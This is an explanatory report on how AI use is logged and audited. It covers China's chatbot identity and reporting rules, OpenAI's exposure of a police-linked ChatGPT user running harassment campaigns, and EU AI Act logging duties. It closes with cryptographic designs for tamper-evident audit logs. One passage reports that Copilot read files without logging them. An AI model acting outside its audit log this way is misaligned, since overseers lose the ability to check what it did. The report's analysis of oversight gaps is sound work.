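The Pentagon kept Anthropic from reading its prompts, but China's government requires companies that offer public chatbots to know who their users are, check what they type and report unlawful use. Yet one of the most detailed accounts of Chinese officials using AI against dissidents comes from the logs of an American company, OpenAI. It reported in February 2026 that someone tied to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on covert operations against critics.

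### What the rules require

China's basic logging duties come from its Cybersecurity Law, a general law on computer networks. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the text as amended in October 2025. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. It raised fines and renumbered articles, so older commentary cites the log rule as Article 21, though it is now Article 23. Four sets of AI rules add to the law.

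| Rules | In force since | Main duties concerning records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017; amended version 1 January 2026 | Keep network logs for at least six months (Art. 23). Require true identity for phone contracts, internet access, publishing and messaging (Art. 26). Help police and state security agencies (Art. 30) |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 10 January 2023 | Verify users' identity (Art. 9). Review prompts and results, keep logs, report illegal content (Art. 10) |
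| Generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Keep records of users who break the law and report them (Art. 14). Give inspectors the data they need (Art. 19) |
| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Put a hidden label in each generated file (Art. 5). Keep logs for at least six months when a user asks for content without a visible label (Art. 9) |
| Human-like interaction measures | 15 July 2026 | Keep network logs, collect users' ages and an emergency contact, and limit the sharing of chats (Art. 16) |

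"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for AI that creates or alters content, including question-and-answer dialogue, so it covers chatbots. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, say a supplier can verify a user through a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service. Since July 2025 that service has been able to give people a code to use in place of their name and card number. This pseudonymisation means the company learns less about the user, but the state can match the code to the person, so the police can still find them.

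In April 2023 regulators proposed a separate identity check for generative AI, which appears in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. They dropped it from the final version, which requires only a service agreement with registered users. This made little difference, because the deep synthesis rule was already in force. The law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), still lists identity checks among suppliers' duties.

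The six-month rule seems to cover mainly metadata, since Article 23 concerns the running of the network and security incidents. The duty to review prompts and keep whatever looks illegal adds content to the record. Under Article 11 of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), suppliers may not "illegally retain" prompts that identify a user, and must promptly handle requests to delete personal information. Because this bans only illegal retention, suppliers can still keep any record that another rule requires.

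Article 14 of the same measures gives suppliers much less discretion than OpenAI had over Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. A Chinese supplier that discovers a user breaking the law must keep the records and report the user, whether or not anyone is in danger. Under that rule, OpenAI might well have called the police, which it never did. But Article 4 of the measures also prohibits content that harms "the nation's image" or incites people to overturn the socialist system. A supplier that fails to report illegal posts risks a penalty under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, so it has a reason to report doubtful ones too.

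A duty to act need not mean calling the police. Under the 2026 rules on companion chatbots, if a user seems about to commit suicide, the supplier must contact the guardian or emergency contact the user named at registration. Suppliers may share chats with third parties only if the user agrees or the law allows it, and users can delete their history. The rules don't cover work assistants or chatbots that only answer questions.

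### How the duties make a user traceable

Together, China's logging rules let the police identify who made an AI-generated picture, though no single rule creates a file on everyone who uses AI. For example, if a woman asks a Chinese image generator for a cartoon of a local official and posts the result, the police could trace it to her.

1. She signs up with her mobile number. Her phone company had to establish her true identity before it connected her.
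2. Software or staff check the prompt and the picture. If they judge either illegal, the supplier keeps the record and reports it.
3. If the picture passes, the supplier puts a hidden label in the file, with its own code and a reference number for the picture.
4. The platform where she posts the cartoon also has her identity. It reads the hidden label and adds its own code and reference number.
5. A police officer who objects to the cartoon reads the label and asks the supplier which account made it. Article 30 obliges the supplier to help with lawful investigations, and does not mention a judge.

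The labels come from AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The measures do not require the reference number to be traceable to an account, but a supplier that files its logs by that number could match the two in seconds. A user can ask for a cartoon without a visible label, but the supplier must then keep a log of the transaction for at least six months, so the people who most want to hide their use of AI leave an extra record.

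The chain would normally lead to one person, but it can break. A screenshot loses the hidden label, although the platform would still know who posted the screenshot. If someone used a borrowed phone or a bought account, the chain would lead the police to the wrong person.

### Stated aims and known cases

The government says its rules are meant to prevent fraud and false information and to maintain public order. The deep synthesis provisions require suppliers to have systems against telecoms fraud and to correct rumours made with their tools. According to IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements*, which quotes the state-run China Daily, regulators introduced labels to combat the misuse of AI and the spread of false information.

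Identity checks would help against fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the report that exposed the police account, also describes a fake dating agency that probably cheated hundreds of Indonesian men a month. OpenAI could say only that the scam "very likely" came from Cambodia. One clue was that users asking ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". A verified phone number would have been a better lead for investigators, unless the gang had bought its accounts.

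But the same logs help catch fraudsters and dissidents. A single sentence in Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids both spreading false information to disrupt the economic or social order and inciting subversion of state power.

Evidence of enforcement against individual AI users is thin. In May 2023 police in Gansu, a province in north-west China, announced that they had detained a man surnamed Hong for allegedly using ChatGPT to write false reports of a fatal train crash. They traced him through the accounts that published the stories, not through ChatGPT's logs, which were in the United States. The police-linked ChatGPT user also described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but nobody has confirmed this account, and it concerns a tweet rather than her use of AI.

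Neither case shows a Chinese chatbot's log leading police to a user, though such cases may well exist. Suppliers send their reports to the authorities, and the generative AI measures do not require anyone to publish how many users are reported. OpenAI's published figures on government requests have gaps, but they give outsiders at least a partial count.

### What the police account typed

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan included hostile comments on social media, accusations of far-right links, and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help.

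At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models running on the police's own computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

The same user regularly had ChatGPT edit reports on what the police called "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, and more than 100 tactics for identifying and silencing critics. Operators had filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts closed, targeted their families, and spread a rumour that one dissident was dead. Lyngaas compares the account to a diary in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*.

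OpenAI banned the user. It concluded that Chinese law enforcement was running a sustained effort to suppress dissent at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that this is a lot to infer from one account. OpenAI's investigators therefore looked for traces of the operations elsewhere.

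| What the user wrote | What investigators found elsewhere | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A plan against Takaichi, then a report naming a hashtag, "right-wing symbiont" | The hashtag and matching memes on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October | Strong evidence that the user knew the campaign from inside, because the plan is older than the posts |
| Operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian | Voice of America reported the rumours in October 2023 | Somebody did this, but the user could have read about it |
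| Operators set up fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts imitating the critic Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 | A good match, and anyone can check the dates |
| Thousands of false complaints led X to restrict Hui's account | X had restricted the account by late November 2025 | The restriction is real, but only X knows the reason |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident | Nothing | Unconfirmed |

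The first row matters most because an impostor could have based a police story on old news, but could hardly have described the campaign's main themes about two weeks before the memes appeared. This still doesn't prove that the user was a police officer. As evidence of an official connection, OpenAI cites a website in the prompts that it had already tied to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI has not published the user's name, police unit or province, and it mostly paraphrases the prompts. CNN asked the Chinese embassy in Washington for comment, but its story contains no reply.

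Prompts can also contain false claims about who is typing. In OpenAI's *Sneer Review* (2025), a user claimed to work for China's propaganda department, but the company said it had no independent evidence of this. Officials writing to their superiors also have reason to exaggerate. The user of the police account recorded failures too, which makes the rest of what they wrote more believable. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. The anti-Takaichi videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had at most four views each.

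Outsiders can check the memes, the dates and the news reports. Only OpenAI can check that the user typed what it says.

### The same access to dissidents' chats

OpenAI could read the police official's drafts because it can read any user's. A student in Shanghai who uses a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, to reach ChatGPT and draft a pro-Taiwan post leaves the same kind of record. American law protects the student better than Chinese law would, since Beijing cannot simply order OpenAI to hand over the chat, and OpenAI has no duty to report political opinions.

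The Chinese police might look for other ways to get chat logs. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of recruiting a security engineer at a Western communications company. The ChatGPT user described operators who forged papers from an American county court to persuade a social media platform to take down an account. It would take little more to forge a warrant for a dissident's chats, or to fake an emergency request, which OpenAI can grant without a judge's order.

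The company's own judgement is a further risk. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed users it believed were linked to a Chinese government contractor. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that they had asked ChatGPT for comic strips about electricity prices and the strain AI data centres put on the power grid. Many Americans sincerely share these concerns, and OpenAI depends on data centres. Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations, acknowledged that "the debate existed already", and the accounts that posted the material were probably fake. Even so, a company that reads private chats to find illegitimate critics of its own industry should have somebody outside checking how it tells them from legitimate ones, but for now the public has to trust OpenAI.

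The same cluster asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. The police account had also described harassing Li. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

China's Cybersecurity Law limits what officials can do with the data they obtain. Article 47 requires them to keep personal information confidential, and Article 32 guards against function creep by forbidding cybersecurity departments to use what they collect for any purpose other than cybersecurity. But Article 30 separately requires network companies to assist the police, and none of these articles provides an independent body to check whether officials comply.

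Police units can avoid this kind of exposure by running a model on their own machines, where no supplier sees the prompts. The official's reports mentioned trials of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anybody can download and run this way. The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public, so they probably don't cover a model that a police unit keeps for itself. A dissident with a powerful enough computer could also run these models privately, but someone who has only a phone would have to use a service that keeps logs.

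## The logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, like China's Cybersecurity Law, requires logs to be kept for at least six months. China's rules help the police find users, while the EU's logging duties are meant to help authorities and suppliers find faults in AI systems. The EU's logs can still identify the people who work with those systems.

### Which systems must keep logs

The Act calls the supplier of an AI system the "provider", and the organisation that uses it, such as an employer or a police force, the "deployer". Its logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices. The others are systems for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, monitoring and evaluating staff, and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features).

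A productivity score like the one the Meta employees describe would probably be high-risk under the EU's AI Act. An ordinary office chatbot would not be, so the Act does not require a log of the insurance clerk's question about the regulator.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (European Commission, *Article 12*). The log has to help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and help the supplier and the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists fields only for biometrics, so suppliers of other systems largely decide what an entry contains. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a checklist for tools that rank job applicants. They suggest logging inputs, outputs and metadata so that the supplier can notice if the tool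 keeps rejecting people from certain linguistic backgrounds.

### A face match checked by two officers

Remote biometric identification has stricter rules because errors can affect some groups more than others. A 2022 draft of the Act, quoted in a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, mentions errors linked to age, ethnicity, race, sex and disability. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, and the log must identify those people.

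Suppose police use a facial recognition system to compare a shop camera's picture of a burglar with their custody photographs. The system finds a match, and two officers confirm it.

| What Article 12 requires | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Wednesday 8 March 2028, 09:14:05 to 09:19:06 |
| Database searched | Regional custody photographs |
| Input that led to a match | Still from the shop's camera |
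| People who verified the match | Officer Moreau, officer Lindqvist |

The system would probably also record when each officer opened and confirmed the match, although the list does not require it. If the log showed that Moreau took three and a half minutes and Lindqvist took four seconds, and the police had arrested the wrong man, his lawyer would want to use Lindqvist's time as evidence that the second check was a formality. But a commander could also use a year of such entries to rank officers by speed or to find out who often rejects matches. An officer who rejects many may be careful or may be bad at recognising faces.

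Even with timestamps, the log entry shows only that two people clicked. A click after four seconds is suspicious, but someone who took three and a half minutes could have been on the phone. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty and still have too little detail to show that human oversight was effective.

The required log entries also lack the information needed to detect the kind of misuse that Flock's logs exposed. They must identify the people who verify a match, but not the person who ran the search or the reason for it. An officer who wants to identify a woman he saw on a train, and plans no official action, doesn't need a colleague to confirm the match. The log would only have to include the time, the database and, if the search found a match, her picture.

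An older law, the EU's 2016 directive on police data, covers much of this gap. It requires logs that show when and why somebody consulted personal data and, as far as possible, who did. It limits the use of these logs to purposes such as checking that the police acted lawfully, but its preamble includes internal disciplinary proceedings among the permitted uses. So Moreau and Lindqvist's employer may use such logs against them if they break the rules, though using the logs to rank officers by speed would be harder to justify.

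National law can exempt the police from the two-person check where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. It is then unclear whom the log has to name.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires police to get authorisation from a judge, or an authority whose decisions a court can review, for a targeted search for a suspect in recorded material, either beforehand or within 48 hours. The burglary search would probably be exempt, because the rule doesn't cover the first identification of a potential suspect based on facts linked to the crime. Police must still document every use in the case file, and the data protection authority can ask to see that record, apart from sensitive operational details. Officers can search Flock's cameras without a warrant or a report to any outside authority.

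### Who keeps the logs

Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. If a recruitment tool runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier will probably hold the logs, and if it runs on the employer's own computers, the employer will. Each must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article requires the logs to be tamper-evident.

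The supplier must keep its technical documentation much longer, for ten years. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that neither rule requires anyone to keep the exact version of the model that was running. If the man arrested in March 2028 sued in 2029, he might find that the supplier still had the documentation but had replaced the model, and that the police had deleted the log. Nobody could then run the shop's picture through the original model again.

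### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the starting date of 2 August 2026, which many guides still give. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old date. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

| System | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment, staff monitoring and face recognition | 2 December 2027 |
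| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to the design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the Act will take full effect in 2028, but a police force with an older face-recognition system may have until 2030 to comply.

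Private employers may be exempt for longer. If a supplier starts selling a staff-monitoring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the exemption covers the tool indefinitely, including copies sold after the deadline. This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes. The exemption also covers the employer's duty to tell staff about the tool.

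The Commission may also relax the logging rules for some products. By August 2027 it must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act, and Article 12 is among the articles it can limit.

### The unfinished standards

The EU's stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A supplier that follows a recognised standard can presume it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

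CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards, but a presentation published by the Council of the EU shows that the deadline moved to August 2026. To save time, the two bodies decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well, and deal with comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. They have since published a standard on quality management, but an overview on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists the logging standard as under development.

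The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, which would leave the Commission and suppliers about six months before the duties begin. The draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft.

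The drafts would settle some questions the Act leaves open. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the international draft includes user IDs "where privacy permits" and calls for rules on who can read, write or delete logs. Under the European draft, if a possible harm is irreversible, the supplier must plan for logs to last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. That could be far longer than six months if suppliers treat a wrongful arrest or a lost job as irreversible.

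The European draft also defines traceability as being able to reconstruct how a system worked in enough detail for an authority or the supplier to check it. The definition does not include checks by people whom the system has rejected or misidentified.

### What limits an employer

Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. The article doesn't require the workers to agree, or the employer to say who will read the logs and for what purpose. One of the British options, a duty to consult staff before introducing monitoring tools, would give them more of a say. The Act does let EU countries keep or adopt laws that protect workers better.

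The stronger limit is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the Act does not override. Like British data protection law, the GDPR lets employers collect personal data only for a specified purpose, and restricts later use and storage accordingly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act's requirements into technical checks, ties the deletion of logs to these principles. An employer that keeps a log to detect faults in a recruitment tool can't simply use it to choose which recruiters to dismiss. But the employer would hold the evidence of such function creep, as in the Meta case.

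#### Works councils and the Hamburg ruling

In Germany, a works council elected by staff can sometimes block a system. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives it a say on rules of conduct at work, devices that monitor staff, and health protection. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

The Hamburg Labour Court applied this law to ChatGPT on 16 January 2024. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), a medical technology company had let staff use the chatbot through private accounts at their own expense, and had published guidelines on its intranet. The works council sought an urgent order banning ChatGPT and removing the guidelines. The court refused, and LexBlog reports that it rejected all three grounds under Section 87. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the judges saw no breach because staff used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through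 a web browser.

The ruling does not let employers use AI however they like. According to Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024), another law firm's summary, it applies only where the employer provides no AI infrastructure of its own. It was also an urgent decision by a lower court.

German courts generally treat technology as a monitoring device if it can be used to monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. With company accounts, a ChatGPT Enterprise spreadsheet that ranks named employees by messages sent clearly meets this test, so the works council should have a say.

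This gives employers an awkward incentive to let staff use private accounts, since they then avoid negotiating with the works council and hold no log of what staff type. But if staff paste clients' files into those accounts, the employer cannot say how much has leaked, like the city council in Eindhoven. The supplier still has the chats, under an agreement with the employee alone.

Police officers like Moreau and Lindqvist would have a staff council under separate public-sector laws. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, notes that Germany's federal staff-council law lacks the specific AI rules found in works-council law, and that some observers want lawmakers to add them. Staff councils do have rights over monitoring technology in general.

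### Who can obtain the entries

Authorities have the easiest access to the logs. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Article 21 as entitling them to a supplier's logs on request and obliging them to keep the information confidential. EU countries must have a data protection authority or a similarly independent body supervise police use of face recognition. That body would then be responsible for the check, whereas in Braselton it rested with the police chief.

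The AI Office, the Commission's own regulator, can also order a company to preserve data, but only for systems the office supervises, including those whose supplier also built the underlying model. The office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

Article 86 entitles a person seriously affected by a decision to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to it and of the decision's main elements, but not to the log. The explanation may also be poor. Punzi and colleagues point out that a company building a recruitment tool on another firm's model receives only limited information about that model. The employer could then tell applicants their scores without being able to explain them.

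The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their own data, which should include log entries about them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a man who had been both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank and wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his customer records. The court held that he could learn when and why they had looked, but could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the colleagues' own rights did not outweigh that need. The police directive lets forces withhold more, for instance to protect an investigation.

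A worker could use the same right to see the entries about their own work. The entries might help an officer whose commander accuses them of careless checks, but would not show how quickly other officers clicked. Similarly, a rejected applicant's own entry cannot show that a tool treats a whole group worse.

An equality body could look for such a pattern, and the 2026 amendments set out how.

1. The applicant takes the complaint to the equality body.
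2. The body asks the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, for the records it needs.
3. If the regulator doesn't have them, it asks the employer or the supplier.

The original Act let such bodies request documentation without going through the regulator. Requests now go through the regulator, which must act "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of days. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

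### Whether six months is too short or too long

The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short for discrimination claims. A rejected applicant in Germany normally has two months to make a claim and three more to go to court, so the log should still exist when the case begins. But in France people have five years from the time the discrimination comes to light, and an employer that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence long before that period ended.

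Patterns also take time to appear. Suppose a tool shortlists 20% of all applicants but only 12% of those with a foreign first language, and 15 people in that group apply each month.

| Logs kept for | Applicants in the group | Shortlisted at 20% | Shortlisted at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90 | 18 | 11 |
| 24 months | 360 | 72 | 43 |

With six months of logs, a fair tool would produce a result of 11 or lower about 4% of the time, so the employer could plausibly blame chance. With two years of logs, it would produce a result of 43 or lower less than once in 10,000 times. A large employer would have enough applicants within six months to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the short period mostly protects smaller employers.

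The privacy objection is that six months is a long time to keep records about people who did nothing wrong. In the face-match example, the system has to keep the picture that led to the match. If the match was wrong, the log still links an innocent man's custody photograph to a burglary, and it also names two officers. Someone could steal the log, or a manager could search it for an unrelated purpose. An employer could also misread six months of entries, as BT misread its records.

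The Act partly addresses this objection, since data protection law can require earlier deletion. But the Act sets no maximum retention period, so a cautious employer might keep everything for years in case a regulator asks for it.

Separate retention periods would probably suit both concerns better than a single one. An employer could delete CVs and pictures after a few months but keep scores and outcomes longer, with codes instead of names. The coded records would still have to show which group each applicant belonged to, which is itself sensitive information.

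Someone who already suspects discrimination can also use Article 18 of the GDPR to make the employer keep data the person needs for a legal claim. This covers only the person's own entries, and the request has to arrive before the employer deletes them. A rejected applicant who hears a year later that others had the same experience would be too late if the employer had kept the logs for only six months.

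## Designs for auditing AI use without reading everything

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs but not to protect them against changes, so a log holder could rewrite an awkward entry before a regulator asks for it. Decades ago, cryptographers worked out how to expose such tampering, and engineers are now applying their methods to logs of AI use. Other designs limit who can read a log or make reading it unnecessary. Preventing changes and preventing reading are separate problems, so a seal that stops a manager from altering the insurance clerk's question about the regulator does not stop the manager from reading it.

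### Making changes visible

A hash is a short, fixed-length code computed from a text. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

A hash chain uses these codes to tie each log entry to the one before it. The plus sign here means joining two texts end to end:

link 1 = hash(entry 1)

link 2 = hash(entry 2 + link 1)

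link 3 = hash(entry 3 + link 2)

If someone edits entry 2, link 2 and every later link change. But the log holder could quickly recompute all the links, so the chain exposes tampering by the log holder only if someone else has kept a copy of a later link. In an office, a staff representative could copy the latest link every Friday. The link is 64 characters long and reveals nothing about what anyone typed.

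To check one old entry in a chain, an auditor needs all the entries after it as well. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in pairs. Suppose a log has eight entries, with hashes a to h:

ab = hash(a + b), cd = hash(c + d), ef = hash(e + f), gh = hash(g + h)

abcd = hash(ab + cd), efgh = hash(ef + gh)

root = hash(abcd + efgh)

An auditor who already holds the root wants proof that the third entry was in the log. The log holder hands over that entry and the codes d, ab and efgh. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd to get abcd, and combines abcd with efgh. If the result equals the root, the auditor has confirmed, without seeing the other seven entries, that the third entry has not changed since the log holder fixed the root.

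Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Proving that an entry is in a log of eight takes three hashes, a log of 1,024 takes ten, and a log of 1,048,576 takes 20. Those 20 hashes total 640 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested both methods on a log of 10,000 invented actions by AI agents. They edited an entry at each of ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and missed the one to the final entry, because no later entry pointed back to it. Adding Merkle trees exposed all ten. A log holder could also keep two versions of the log, each internally consistent, and show them to different people. The tests exposed this only when the system had already published the trees' roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that the log holder cannot rewrite.

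### What it costs

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured a different system, which gives the caller a signed receipt for each logged decision.

| Step | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one entry with the full protection | 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, against 272 bytes for a plain log | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Publishing the roots for 100,000 entries, one root per 100 entries | About $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, $6,885 on the main Ethereum one | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
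| Signing an entry before it is safely on disk | 0.14 milliseconds | Beshane |
| Signing an entry only once it is safely on disk | 16 milliseconds | Beshane |
| Sealing 100,000 entries in one tree | 97 milliseconds | Beshane |
| Checking one proof | 0.004 milliseconds | Beshane |

At the first system's rates, protecting the 3.83 million searches of Prescott's cameras in the first half of 2026 would have taken about three minutes of computing, 2 gigabytes of storage and $88 in blockchain fees, so a police department or its supplier could hardly object to the expense.

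The slowest part of logging is waiting for the disk. If a system answers first and saves the entry later, a crash in between can erase the record of something that has already happened. Waiting took Beshane's system 16 milliseconds, which a chatbot user would not notice, but it limited the system to about 240 entries a second. Beshane rebuilt the system because the code released with an earlier version could not reproduce that version's published speeds. That failure is a good reason to be suspicious of any supplier who promises complete logging without slowing the system down.

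### What a seal cannot prove

A valid proof shows that an entry has not changed since somebody fixed the root, but not that the entry was true. When an officer in Shively logged more than 2,000 searches as a drug investigation, a proof would have shown only that the false reason had not been altered.

A seal also cannot prove that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves nothing to seal. Zack Korman found that Copilot had read files without logging them, and every proof over that log would still have passed. Signed receipts help a little, because a user who holds one can challenge the log holder to produce the matching entry, but an action that never reaches the recorder generates no receipt.

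An intruder who takes over the machine can write false entries from then on, so the seal protects only earlier entries. The more often the log holder publishes a root, the fewer past entries the intruder can falsify. With one entry a second and a root for every 100 entries, up to about 100 seconds of records are exposed at any time.

A seal also does not preserve the data. If roots had been published before Flock stripped names and plates from its network logs, a department could have proved that old records had changed, but it would still have needed its own copy to recover the names.

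### Codes instead of names

Pseudonymisation protects people only if readers cannot work out whom each code refers to. The hash of a name is a convenient code because it is always the same for the same person, but this also lets anyone with a staff list hash every name on it and compare the results. Beshane points out that hashing does not hide data with few possible values. A seven-character number plate has at most 36⁷ (about 78 billion) possibilities, and a modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second.

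Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this. Whoever holds the key can unmask everyone, so the protection depends on that person. Recording each unmasking, as Anthropic's Smart Reports do, helps if someone independent reads the record.

Separate roles help more. One person can ask for the name behind a log entry, a second can approve the request, and a third can review the approvals each month without being able to make any. None of them can then misuse the log alone. In a Claude Enterprise account, by contrast, the Primary Owner can do all three jobs.

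### Keys that need three people

Separate roles are software rules that an administrator may be able to change. Splitting the key is harder to get around. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret among five people so that any three can recover it, while any two learn nothing. His method relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Suppose the key is the number 42. A computer picks a parabola that equals 42 at x = 0, such as y = 42 + 5x + 3x², and gives each custodian one point on it.

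| Custodian | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Head of security | 1 | 50 |
| Head of legal | 2 | 64 |
| First staff representative | 3 | 84 |
| Second staff representative | 4 | 110 |
| Outside auditor | 5 | 142 |

The first three custodians can recover the key by subtraction. Their values rise by 14 and then by 20, so the step grows by 6. Steps on a parabola always grow by the same amount, so the step before must have been 8, and the key, which is the value at zero, is 50 − 8 = 42. The heads of security and legal can work out only the step of 14, which fits any key. Real systems use far longer numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two shares don't rule out any key.

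Five custodians can form ten groups of three. No group consists only of the employer's people, and only one group, made up of the two staff representatives and the auditor, includes none of them. That group would matter if the person under suspicion ran the organisation, as the police chief in Braselton ran his department.

Suppose this is the insurance company where the clerk works, and that details of 40 policyholders appear on a website.

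1. The log shows the time, tool and size of each chatbot session under a code for each employee, but the text is encrypted.
2. A security analyst, who has no share of the key, finds three large uploads in the week before the leak. The analyst asks to open them and gives a reason.
3. The head of legal, one staff representative and the auditor agree. The system releases the keys to those three sessions and no others.
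4. One upload contains the 40 policyholders. The same three custodians approve a second request, to learn the name behind the code.
5. A separate log records both requests and how each custodian voted. The employee receives a copy within 30 days.

The clerk's question about the regulator stays encrypted throughout. A manager who wanted to read it would have to persuade somebody outside management.

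Existing software can open chosen log entries without opening the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate a separate key for each entry from a key for its batch, so an auditor investigating three entries in a thousand gets only three keys. But anyone who obtains the batch key, for example by subpoena, can open the whole batch. Split keys have the same limit. They restrain an employer much more than a court, which could order the custodians to combine their shares.

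They also depend on how the employer divides the shares. Suppose both heads of department want to read the log for a bad reason, and each of the other three custodians has a 10% chance of giving way. The two need one more share:

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

If the employer held only one share and two unconnected auditors held one each, the employer would need two of the other four custodians to cooperate, and the chance would fall to about 5%. These figures are invented and, like the earlier ones for outside readers of an AI company's logs, assume that each person decides independently.

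Requiring three custodians can also delay access. Finding them on a Sunday night may take hours, which matters if a message in the log suggests that somebody is in danger. The system could let one custodian open an entry in an emergency and immediately notify the other four. The notice would not undo the access if the custodian had falsely claimed an emergency, but it would make repeated false claims hard to hide.

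### Counting conversations with Clio

Many questions about AI use are about patterns, such as whether staff are pasting client files into a chatbot, and can be answered without anyone's name. Anthropic built a system called Clio for such questions. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works.

1. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Its instructions tell it to omit private details.
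2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or contain too few conversations.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Analysts browse the groups, which range from broad subjects to narrow ones such as running a role-playing game.

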